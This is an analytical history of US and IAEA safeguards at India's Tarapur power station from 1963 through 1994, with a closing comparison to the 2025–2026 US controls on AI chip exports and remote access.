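India first designed the project around natural uranium. Charles Thomas of the State Department told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1963 that an American company, probably Westinghouse, had asked to offer an enriched-uranium reactor as well. India then received seven proposals from Britain, France, Canada and the United States, and the two lowest bids were American. *From the peaceful atom to the peaceful explosion*, a study of Indian and French nuclear cooperation, also cites cost as a reason India gave up the French offer. The United States added a loan of up to $80 million, repayable over 40 years at a charge of 0.75 per cent, and let India defer payment for the first load of fuel.

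The cheaper reactors made India dependent on a foreign supplier of enriched uranium, which in practice meant the United States. The agreement for cooperation of 8 August 1963 was meant to make that dependence tolerable. In Article II, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), the AEC promised to sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for Tarapur, up to a net 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. Officials expected this supply to last 25 years and allowed about five more for construction, so the agreement ran for 30 years from 25 October 1963. It was the first in which the United States promised to fuel a foreign reactor for so long.

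In return, India agreed to run the station on "no other special nuclear material" than American enriched uranium and the plutonium made from it. India therefore had to buy its enriched uranium from the United States, and all the fuel in the reactors came under safeguards. The restriction also helped India maintain its position that a seller of equipment had no right to inspect it. Article VI recorded that India accepted safeguards on the reactors only because the American fuel inside them would require inspection anyway.

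### Why India objected to the IAEA but let Americans in

India still objected mainly that IAEA safeguards discriminated against less industrialised countries. An Indian statement in the State Department's files added that states recently freed from colonial rule feared losing some of their independence if something as vital as power production came under foreign control.

Henry Smyth, who helped negotiate the Tarapur agreement, explained to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the charge that inspections were discriminatory. An industrial country could build its own reactors and avoid inspection, while a developing country had to import them and accept the conditions attached. Smyth also thought India was generally uneasy about foreign inspectors and the possible loss of sovereignty.

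India had not always preferred American inspectors. When Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked Jawaharlal Nehru to accept safeguards on reactors India was buying, Nehru wrote back opposing both bilateral and IAEA safeguards. According to a State Department record, he repeated the charge of discrimination and feared that accepting safeguards would harm India's prestige.

By 1963 India had accepted American inspection at Tarapur. The reactors, loan and fuel were valuable, and the agreement set no terms for India's programme beyond that one power station. The negotiators also chose tactful wording. Article VI provided for "periodic exchanges of visits" and did not use the word "inspector". But it gave American personnel full access to Tarapur and to any Indian plant processing its fuel, with the right to take their own measurements. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, told the committee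 that these safeguards were the same in substance as those in other American power agreements.

IAEA inspection was a bigger concession because India had publicly opposed it. Smyth said the Indians felt strongly that they should not be the only government under the agency's safeguards. During the talks they also suggested that the United States might stay involved for a trial period after the IAEA took over, but Washington insisted that the agency have the main responsibility.

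### A transfer with no date

Senator John Pastore, the committee's chairman, had seen the problem by February 1963, when he wrote to Glenn Seaborg that any agreement should require India to admit the IAEA once the agency had a suitable system. He dismissed a promise of "sympathetic consideration" as "pussyfooting", and argued that the United States should set a precedent while India was asking it to finance the project.

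The final text was stronger than the wording Pastore disliked. Article VIII laid down these steps:

1. The IAEA would adopt safeguards for reactors of Tarapur's size.
2. "At a reasonable time to be mutually agreed upon", the two governments would consult on whether those safeguards were "generally consistent" with Article VI.
3. If they were, the governments would ask the IAEA to enter into a trilateral agreement.
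4. India could delay the start of IAEA safeguards until the station reached "reliable full-power operation".

The agreement defined the last of these as one year after the station had first run at full power for 100 hours without a break, not counting any period when either reactor was shut down for more than four weeks. India wanted to avoid disruption while it was learning to run the plant. But the clause tied the transfer to the performance of a station that did not yet exist, so a construction delay or a faulty reactor would also postpone the start of IAEA inspections.

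If the governments could not agree on the terms of a transfer, either could end the 1963 agreement, and India would have to return its fuel in exchange for payment. But the United States first had to give India enough notice to arrange another source of power. General Electric, which built Tarapur, expected to need about 52 months to build it, so India might have needed years of notice.

Washington also could not use this right until its other partners had widely accepted IAEA safeguards or similar provisions. Smyth considered this fair. He said the Americans had made clear to India that Euratom, which inspected its own members, did not count, though this had been "a difficult point". The treaty does not mention this exception.

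The Board of Governors adopted rules for large reactors in February 1964, but the trilateral agreement came nearly seven years later. Tarapur began commercial operation in the autumn of 1969. The Board approved the request for a transfer on 25 February 1970, and the three parties signed the agreement in Vienna on 27 January 1971. These dates suggest that India used its right to wait for a year of reliable operation, although neither agreement records that India formally invoked that right.

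### What the IAEA took over in 1971

The agreement, published as INFCIRC/154, took effect on the day it was signed. The first inventory listed the two reactors and about 83 tonnes of uranium, which contained 1,865 kilograms of uranium-235.

India's terms differed from Japan's. The IAEA applied its own standard procedures under the Japanese agreements, but Section 12 of the Indian agreement gave it "the rights and obligations of the United States" in the inspection paragraphs of Article VI. IAEA personnel therefore came to Tarapur under rules that India had negotiated with Washington in 1963. They received monthly reports and had full access whenever American fuel or plutonium produced from it was present, but they had to limit their access to what effective checking required. The IAEA's own rules would also have allowed access at all times to a station this large, so the difference in practice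 was probably small.

The United States kept more rights in India than it had in Japan. Section 4 suspended its right to carry out safeguards but left its other rights under the 1963 agreement untouched, including the right to end cooperation after a breach and demand the return of equipment, fuel and plutonium. Any party could end the trilateral agreement on six months' notice, but otherwise it would last as long as the 1963 agreement.

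As under the Japanese agreements, either government could substitute equivalent material for safeguarded plutonium, and the United States promised not to put any Tarapur plutonium it bought to military use.

### The test of 1974 and the end of American fuel

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from Cirus, a 40-megawatt (thermal) research reactor that India had built with Canadian help. The Tarapur agreements did not cover Cirus, and the IAEA had no right to inspect it. In 1963 the AEC had cited India's work on a 40-megawatt reactor of this kind to reassure Pastore that Indian engineers were competent to run Tarapur.

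The test exposed a weakness in the wording of the Tarapur safeguards, though it did not show that the safeguards had failed. India had promised not to use Tarapur's plutonium for atomic weapons or any other military purpose, and the 1963 agreement defined a weapon by its "principal purpose". A government that called its explosive peaceful could argue that the promise did not cover it. The trilateral agreement repeated the ban on military use without mentioning explosives.

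The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* says that the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, as a direct response to the test. The United States halted its own nuclear exports to India a few years later under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred exports to a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. India refused. The law allowed a grace period, and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter authorised two more shipments of fuel for Tarapur. An attempt in Congress to block them narrowly failed, but the dispute over later deliveries continued.

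India argued that it had kept its side of the bargain at Tarapur. It had bought reactors designed for enriched uranium, accepted inspectors and promised to use no other supplier's fuel. Congress then added a condition about plants that the 1963 agreement did not cover. An Indian commentary, *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), says the American action left Tarapur "high and dry".

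The treaty text largely supports the charge that the United States broke its promise. The 1963 agreement allowed it to end cooperation if India broke its guarantees or the transfer talks failed, and neither had happened. Article V made American exports of equipment subject to American laws and licences, but expressly excluded nuclear fuel. Article II, which covered the fuel, provided only that a separate contract would settle terms and delivery. American officials could argue that this contract made the fuel subject to export licensing, or that India's nuclear test had changed the political basis of the deal. A later act of Congress could bind the officials who issued licences, but it could not by itself release the United States from its promise to India.

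The commentary overstates the effect on the station. It dates the suspension to the mid-1970s, before American deliveries had ended, and Tarapur later found other fuel. India had promised to use only American uranium, so it needed American consent to buy elsewhere. The United Nations' *No. 7117. Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States* records that the two governments amended the 1963 agreement by an exchange of notes in New Delhi on 30 November 1982. France then supplied the fuel, followed by China in the 1990s and later Russia. The IAEA continued to inspect the station as the suppliers changed.

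India still remembered the cut-off when it negotiated with Washington and the IAEA again after 2005. The preamble to its 2009 IAEA safeguards agreement says India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign fuel supplies fail.

### The spent fuel and the expiry of 1993

The fate of the spent American fuel at Tarapur remained unsettled after American deliveries ended. India wanted to reprocess the fuel and use the plutonium. Under Article II, it could do so in its own plants only after the two governments jointly determined that safeguards could work there. India built a reprocessing plant at Tarapur, but the United States withheld its agreement, and the spent fuel accumulated.

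India had a reasonable case here too. Its representative in Vienna wrote, in a letter quoted in the IAEA's *Accord avec le Gouvernement indien relatif à l'application de garanties* (1994), that India and the agency had concluded detailed arrangements for this reprocessing on 12 August 1980. The IAEA was evidently prepared to apply safeguards to the work, but the treaty also required American agreement. Washington therefore kept control over the spent fuel for years after it had stopped supplying new fuel.

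That control depended on an agreement that was about to expire. India wrote the letter on 19 August 1993, two months before the 30-year term ended. It planned to run Tarapur for many more years on mixed-oxide fuel, which combines uranium with recovered plutonium, and said that it would soon begin reprocessing the spent fuel. The 1963 agreement had no clause extending the American right of consent after the agreement expired. The AEC had long maintained that safeguards on American material outlived an agreement, but that was a claim to inspect the fuel, not to stop India from reprocessing it.

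Both the 1963 agreement and the trilateral agreement expired on 24 October 1993. The suspended US inspection rights expired too, so the United States could not revive them. India offered in a letter to continue IAEA safeguards voluntarily, without the United States. The IAEA Board approved a temporary arrangement on 4 October and extended it in December.

| Period | Who could inspect Tarapur | Legal basis |
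|---|---|---|
| October 1963 to January 1971 | United States | Article VI of the 1963 agreement |
| January 1971 to October 1993 | IAEA | Trilateral agreement, using the terms of Article VI |
| October 1993 to February 1994 | IAEA | Temporary exchanges of letters with India |
| From 1 March 1994 | IAEA | New agreement between India and the IAEA |

The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) was stronger than the old agreement in two respects. First, India promised not to use the material for "any nuclear explosive device", so it could no longer exempt an explosion by calling it peaceful. Second, the agreement had no expiry date, and India could not end it by giving notice. It would last until safeguards had ended on every item or both parties agreed to end it. Safeguards also covered any later generations of plutonium that India made from the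 material.

The new agreement gave India the terms on equipment that it had wanted in 1963. The trilateral agreement had listed the two reactors themselves. The new agreement listed only nuclear material, and covered a plant only while safeguarded material was inside. The reactors could have left safeguards if India had removed all such material and found fuel free of conditions, but foreign suppliers' conditions made that unlikely.

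India's offer in 1993 looks surprising after its long opposition, and the letter gives no reason for it. The most likely reason is that India still needed foreign fuel and could hardly expect to buy it for an uninspected station. By then the IAEA had also been inspecting Tarapur for more than twenty years, and accepting inspections there had not forced India to open the rest of its programme.

### The cost of promising fuel first

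Senator Albert Gore asked Ramey in 1963 whether it would have been better to complete more of the steps towards IAEA inspection before bringing the agreement to Congress. Ramey answered that this would have delayed the project substantially. But he also told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the timing of the agency's rules hardly mattered, because the reactors would not be ready for years. This suggests that Washington could have avoided the delay by signing in 1963, letting construction begin, and making the first delivery of fuel depend on a completed trilateral agreement. The IAEA had suitable rules about five years before the station started up.

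The loan offered another opportunity to require a transfer to the IAEA. Before releasing any money, the American aid agency required India to meet detailed conditions on matters such as customs clearance, insurance and connections to the power grid, but it did not include the transfer among them.

Once the United States had signed the agreement, it could not press India with short renewals, as it did with Turkey and Brazil, because India did not need a renewal until 1993. The only comparable threat was to end the agreement, which would have meant shutting down a power station that American taxpayers had financed.

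The delay did limited harm, because the station was under construction for most of the seven years and American personnel had the right to inspect it in the meantime. The 30-year supply promise did more harm when American policy changed after 1974, because the United States could insist on new conditions only by withholding fuel it had agreed to sell. With shorter supply periods, it could have asked for a ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, or for wider safeguards, as a condition of the next contract. India might still have refused, but it could not have accused the United States of breaking its word.

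If Washington had demanded in 1963 that IAEA inspectors be used from the first day, India might have bought a different reactor under weaker controls. India had other bidders, and its original plan for natural uranium would have given it more freedom over fuel. Some suppliers were also prepared to be lenient. According to a State Department record, Canada had agreed in a deal with India to let the Indians inspect themselves, and that the two countries would jointly write any report on a Canadian audit. Both governments wanted to keep the arrangement quiet.

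This risk is a good argument for promising India a secure supply of fuel, but a weaker one for leaving the transfer date open. India had already accepted IAEA inspection in principle and mainly wanted protection from disruption and from being singled out. A firm deadline for the transfer, with fuel deliveries conditional on meeting it, could have given India time to start the station without making the timetable depend on a further agreement between the two governments.

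## What the IAEA did with the task, and what it could not see

Tarapur came under IAEA inspection more than seven years after the first American-supplied reactors in Japan did. During those years the agency was learning how to inspect, with few inspectors and, at first, little to inspect.

In April 1965 Myron Kratzer of the AEC told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the IAEA had inspected 20-odd facilities in 11 countries. In some cases the inspectors visited before an agreement took effect and only checked that the country had a proper system of records. The arrangements already made would bring inspectors to about 20 of the agency's roughly 80 members.

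Charles Thomas of the State Department said the IAEA had nine authorised inspectors. Henry Smyth listed eleven by nationality the same afternoon, and neither explained the difference. The agency first filled the post of Inspector General, who led the inspectors, in September 1964, ten months after the first trilateral agreement took effect. It appointed Allan McKnight, an Australian who had sat on the Board for seven years. Smyth thought the staff competent but said they needed more people, including accountants.

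Smyth also warned the committee against reading too much into the early results. Nearly all the agency's work so far had involved research reactors or other very small ones, and Yankee was the only large reactor it had inspected. He expected "the real test of the whole system" to come over the next four or five years, when big power stations would bring in significant amounts of material.

### From 31 inspections a year to 139

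The work grew slowly at first and then quickly. The figures in the table come from the IAEA's *Annual Report of the Board of Governors to the General Conference* (1969 and 1970). Each year runs from July to June.

| | 1967–68 | 1968–69 | 1969–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 31 | 64 | 139 |
| Countries inspected | 16 | 11 | 17 |
| Reactors and power stations at the end of the year | 68 | 70 | 78 |
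| Other places with separate accounts at the end of the year | 37 | 37 | 78 |

In the first of these years, the agency made less than one visit for every three facilities under its safeguards. Many were reactors too small for the agency to have a right to routine inspections, but coverage was still thin. Two years later, it made nearly one visit per facility. About a third of the non-power reactors were in Japan.

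By June 1970 the Board had approved 44 safeguards agreements with 32 states. Of these, 26 were transfer agreements, and 22 of the transfers involved American supplies. Most of the governments that had hesitated in 1965 were now on the list. Israel's transfer took effect in June 1966, Indonesia's in December 1967 and Brazil's in October 1968. Turkey's followed in June 1969, three years after the expiry of a one-year extension meant to settle the matter. Sweden and Switzerland, which Smyth had expected to follow in 1965, were still not on the list.

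The agency held its first formal course for new inspectors in June 1969, seven years after its first inspection. Ten staff members spent a month studying the legal rules, the procedures for each type of plant and the use of instruments. By March 1976 the operations division had 43 inspectors.

Safeguards were also starting to cost members noticeably more. The IAEA's proposed 1971 budget, $13.8 million in total, raised members' compulsory contributions by about $1.2 million, and safeguards accounted for roughly half of the increase. Developing countries had some reason to resent this, because the agency paid for much of its technical assistance from voluntary contributions. In 1969 it could provide only about 26 per cent, by value, of the experts and equipment that members requested from its regular programme. The agency kept the cost of developing inspection methods down by relying on members'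 laboratories. The fifteen research contracts current in 1969–70 were worth only $103,800 in total.

### Why a light load helped

Nine or eleven inspectors could not have watched many large power stations, but they could manage a few research reactors that each allowed one or two visits a year. Their mistakes were also unlikely to do much harm, because at Yankee's ratio of plutonium to heat, a 5-megawatt research reactor would make less than a kilogram of plutonium a year. Smyth valued this period because the inspectors gained practice and found problems that would have been very hard to foresee. Host governments also had several years to get used to foreign inspectors before visits became frequent.

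For the same reason, the early record is weak evidence that inspection could stop anyone from making a bomb. A government that wanted a weapon would have gained little by stealing nuclear material from most of these reactors.

The IAEA's harder work was just beginning as the decade ended. The June 1970 list named ten power stations, some not yet running, with a combined capacity of about 2,900 megawatts of electricity. If they turned a third of their heat into electricity and made plutonium at Yankee's rate, they would produce about 1,450 kilograms a year. At the end of 1969, the IAEA had a total of 824 kilograms of plutonium under safeguards, up from 529 a year earlier. The agency's computer studies indicated that by 1980 its main task would be safeguarding accumulated plutonium.

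The IAEA's instruments were improving. In 1969 it reported that inspectors had so far used their portable instruments mainly to identify material, not to measure how much there was. By the following year it had tested a way to verify the quantity of plutonium stored at Zebra, a British research reactor. It had also sealed two recording devices into a Danish research reactor for a year. One measured the total heat the reactor produced, which inspectors can use to estimate how much plutonium it has made. The total differed from the operators' figure by less than 1 per cent. This partly addressed the AEC staff's 1965 worry that operators could tamper with an ordinary power meter.

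But even a small percentage of a large flow can be enough plutonium for a bomb. A trial at an American reprocessing plant showed that an independent account could detect a loss of 1.2 per cent of the plutonium passing through. If the ten stations' full annual output went through such plants, 1.2 per cent would be about 17 kilograms. The IAEA later adopted 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which a state could make one bomb.

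### The reactor that was not on the list

Better measurement could not help at a plant the inspectors had no right to enter. At the April 1965 hearing, Representative Bates asked how many reactors Israel had, and Kratzer named two. One was the American-supplied reactor at Nahal Soreq, whose inspection Israel had just agreed to transfer to the IAEA. He described the other as a test reactor of about 20 megawatts at an Israeli research institution in the Negev desert. Bates then turned to inspections in the United States.

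The Negev reactor, near the town of Dimona, had a power of about 20 megawatts, four times that of the reactor at Nahal Soreq. Israel had built it with French help, so neither Israel's agreement with the United States nor the later transfer to the IAEA covered it. The only Israeli reactor on the IAEA's list of June 1970 is the 5-megawatt one at Nahal Soreq. At Yankee's ratio of plutonium to power, a 20-megawatt reactor would make more than 3 kilograms of plutonium a year, and one that ran on natural uranium would probably make more. Most outside observers believe that Israel used Dimona to make plutonium for nuclear weapons, although its government has never confirmed this.

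The IAEA could have done everything the agreement required and still missed such a programme, because the safeguards were item-specific, covering only listed material and equipment and whatever these produced. Inspectors at Nahal Soreq could have counted every fuel element, found nothing missing and correctly reported that Israel was keeping its promise about American supplies, but their report would have contained no information about Dimona.

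Inspectors could have followed American uranium to Dimona, so Israel only had to keep the two fuel supplies apart. But safeguards did not cover expertise, so staff trained on the American reactor were free to use their skills at Dimona.

South Africa was a second such case. It was among the first twelve countries to transfer, and the 1970 list included its 20-megawatt SAFARI-1 reactor. The country still built nuclear weapons, which it later gave up. A third case was Cirus, the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

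Fischer calls safeguards on individual plants or fuel supplies "clearly inadequate to deter proliferation". That is fair for a state able to build or buy a reactor without inspection, but too harsh for a country like Thailand or Greece in the 1960s, whose only reactor on the IAEA's list was a small one supplied by the United States. If a country had nothing else, a list of American supplies covered its whole nuclear programme. Once it got reactors or fuel from another source, the list was incomplete, and the agreement gave the IAEA no way to find that out.

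### From listed items to all nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, covered all peaceful nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons, whoever had supplied it. Israel did not join. If it had, it would have had to declare the uranium and plutonium at Dimona.

Latin American countries had made a similar commitment in the 1967 Tlatelolco Treaty. Mexico put all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards on 6 September 1968, eighteen months before the NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970. By the end of June 1970, four Soviet bloc countries (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland) had told the agency they were ready to negotiate agreements under the NPT.

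The agency now needed a method for whole countries. Panels of experts that met in Vienna and Tokyo in 1969 favoured material balance accounting. It divides a country's nuclear plants into areas and, for each one, compares what should be there with what inspectors and operators measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15. It should then hold 55. If the operators measure 54.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. The calculation is the same wherever the plutonium came from, which suited a treaty that covered all of a country's material.

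A committee open to every IAEA member began work on the new safeguards agreements on 12 June 1970. According to a United Nations record, Sigvard Eklund told the General Assembly the following year that the committee's success was perhaps the agency's most significant event of the year. The Board approved the resulting system in 1971 as INFCIRC/153.

### What became of the trilateral agreements

In countries that joined the treaty, the trilateral agreements soon had little practical use. INFCIRC/153 provides that a country's new agreement should suspend the agency's safeguards under earlier agreements while the new one is in force. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976, two years before the protocol that suspended safeguards under its agreement with Britain.

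A country that left the treaty could therefore have faced two older sets of inspection rights, first the IAEA's rights over listed supplies and then the supplier's own, as long as the agreements that granted them were still in force.

Item-specific agreements remained the basis for inspection in countries outside the treaty. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) names six leading developing countries still outside it in 1980: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. The Board had approved item-specific agreements with all six by June 1970, and the main weakness of such agreements mattered most in these countries.

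### Did the transfers prepare the way for the treaty?

Fischer argues that the safeguards of the 1960s gave the NPT "a tested verification system" to build on. The 1970 list supports him. Eight of the ten power stations on it came under safeguards through transfer agreements. The United States and Britain had volunteered the other two, Yankee and Bradwell. Without the transfers, the IAEA would have had 18 agreements instead of 44, and its list would have included no power stations in countries where the treaty would require it to inspect.

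The transfers came before the NPT, but this does not prove that they led to it, because both may have resulted partly from better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Looking back*, an article for the IAEA's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer writes that American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963. He links this both to the agency's takeover of suppliers' inspections and to its complete set of rules. The United States needed Soviet help far more for a worldwide treaty than it had for the first transfers, and American officials had not planned the transfers as preparation for the NPT.

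The IAEA's inspection experience was also not enough to persuade the countries whose membership mattered most. Japan had admitted IAEA inspectors since 1963, yet it shared West Germany's commercial objections to the treaty. The United States and Britain helped persuade these governments by offering, as part of the bargain, to open their own civil plants to inspection.

The 1971 system also limited the inspectors. The 1965 rules had allowed them access to large reactors at all times, but routine inspections now normally gave access only to agreed "strategic points" in plants that the government had declared. The agency had to keep human inspections to a minimum, partly to reduce the opportunities for industrial espionage. The treaty covered far more of a country's nuclear industry but gave inspectors less freedom inside each plant.

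Even with these limits, Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons did not settle their agreement with the IAEA until 1973, and those members ratified the treaty only in 1975. They had a reason to finish because, as Fischer explains, the treaty in practice barred the United States from fuelling Belgian, Italian and West German reactors until those countries had ratified it and accepted its safeguards. Washington had used the same kind of pressure on Turkey and Brazil but had exempted Euratom, which the treaty no longer allowed it to do.

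The transfers gave the treaty a working inspectorate, while the main industrial countries consented through a new bargain. By 1987 the agency had safeguards agreements with 96 states, three times as many as in 1970.

Because of the limits in that bargain, IAEA safeguards failed to detect an extensive nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had ratified the treaty in October 1969. The programme came to light only in 1991. Unlike Israel, which had never promised to open Dimona, Iraq was breaking its agreement by hiding its work. But the inspectors' practical position was much the same in both countries, because they visited the plants a government declared and had little means of finding others.

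Ozga sees this as the result of a system that gave up rigour to gain broad acceptance. The system could not reassure everyone, so some governments took their own measures. The United States, for example, passed a law in 1978 that ended fuel exports to India. After 1991 the IAEA's members reviewed the 1971 system, aiming to let inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work.

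## What AI compute agreements let the United States monitor

Advanced AI chips present the United States with much the same problem as reactors did in 1955. Developers train and run large AI models in data centres, on thousands of specialised chips that are mostly American designs. The US government wants to sell these chips abroad without letting China and certain other countries benefit from them. A buyer could cheat by shipping the chips on, as it might have done with uranium, or by letting a Chinese company use them over the internet. IAEA inspectors did not have to check for remote use, because nobody could extract plutonium from a reactor that way.

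By the end of 2026, the conditions on these sales came from agreements between governments, from US export rules and licences, and from companies' own promises. The agreements attracted more attention, but most of the detailed public terms were in the export rules.

### The agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership". The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes it as a framework for cooperating on critical technologies and protecting them through "a set of joint commitments". The first project was a 1-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to sources cited in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE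 might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

According to a White House statement that Reuters quoted, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with "strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology". The UAE's ambassador in Washington listed more specific checks in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*: regular audits, third-party validations and active oversight by both governments. His list leaves open who appoints the auditors, who reads their findings and whether American officials may enter a data centre and count the chips, the kind of questions that Japan's 1958 agreement answered in a single article.

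The United States and the UAE have described their agreement in statements but do not appear to have published its text, so outsiders cannot tell how far it is legally binding. A joint working group first met on 26 March 2026. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that the United States promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". This wording suggests that the UAE must keep showing that it complies, but leaves unclear who decides whether it does.

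Even less is public about the agreements with Saudi Arabia. A White House fact sheet of 18 November 2025 announced a memorandum of understanding on AI. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, quotes its promise to give the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The next day the two foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which covers the supply of advanced chips. *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership* (Digital Policy Alert) classifies it as a government-to-government framework. The ministers' joint statement, *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement* (Al Riyadh Daily), refers to a long-term economic security partnership. The phrase about foreign influence gives the purpose of the Saudi arrangement but does not establish a right to inspect anything.

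The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on AI supply chains. The UAE Embassy describes membership in terms of trust and resilient partnerships. For most other countries that buy American chips, the relevant conditions are in US export law.

### A list of approved buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. In October 2025, The National's *US 'approves first Nvidia chips' to the UAE to deepen AI partnership* relayed a report that BIS had issued the first licences under the May agreement. AGSI noted that these were reportedly for American customers operating in the UAE, and that clear public details were lacking. BIS generally keeps individual licences confidential, but some conditions are known in outline. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) mentions "rigorous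 security and reporting requirements", a phrase that doesn't specify what companies had to report.

From 10 July 2026, selected buyers in the UAE no longer needed a licence. BIS published the terms in full, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The following could now receive advanced chips licence-free:

- agencies of the UAE government, including its armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
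- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
- the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list. A company can ask BIS to add it, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on the list. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to confirm this for each shipment and to keep up their usual checks on end use, sanctions and records.

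The rule therefore controls who is involved much more closely than what happens afterwards. It sets no inspection schedule and gives American officials no stated right of access to a data centre. But BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling.

The terms for G42 and Core42 resemble the short extensions that the AEC once gave to Israel and Turkey. The two companies' approval lasts just under nine months. To keep it, they must become American companies by the deadline or apply again, whereas Turkey had to accept a different inspector. US courts and regulators can reach an American company more easily, which may be more useful to BIS than an occasional visit to a foreign company.

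In announcing the approval, BIS (2026) also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

The rule legally binds exporters and anyone who later re-exports or transfers the chips. It does not bind the United States towards the UAE as a treaty would, and it gives the UAE no signed promise like the one India could cite when its fuel stopped. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period and could withdraw it the same way.

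### Chips that stay put while the customer changes

The July rule covered chips going to one country. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips were renting them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. BIS had encouraged the belief that this was legal by advising in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing fell outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

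A new rule changed this on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

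"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Data centres that pool their work through a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

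BIS gets its information through the companies in the supply chain:

1. The exporter asks the data centre what checks it makes on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.
2. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping.
3. The exporter keeps records of the answers. It also warns the data centre that it will need permission if it later starts serving such customers above the threshold.
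4. If the data centre's customers change in that way, its owner or operator must apply for a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

The fourth step resembles the old principle of "pursuit", under which American rights followed uranium into its products, while here they follow a chip into each new rental contract. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rights apply even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.

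Suppose a data centre in Norway has 10,000 H100s. A Chinese company rents 500 of them directly and another 400 through a firm in Singapore that it secretly controls. The 900 chips total 14.4 million TPP, enough that the operator needs a licence. If the operator treats the firm as Singaporean, it counts only 8 million TPP of Chinese use and thinks it doesn't need one. The chips are in the right place and the totals are correct, so only knowledge of the firm's ownership would reveal the breach.

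The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The United States puts pressure on host governments without asking them to sign an agreement, since those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export rules.

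Data centres already serving the listed companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. In May, BIS (2026) told bona fide operators that its latest guidance did not require them to stop using installed chips. But BIS now says that some of this rental business has been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

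### The inspection programme that BIS abolished

BIS once had a programme closer to the nuclear model. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which let approved data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, the operator might have to give details of its customers and security, and the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* adds that the terms could include on-site reviews and regular reports.

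This resembled the AEC's arrangements in combining a government's assurance, an operator's reports and site visits. The November rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An individual licence can still require a site visit, but American rules no longer offer data centres a standard way to get easier supply in exchange for accepting inspection.

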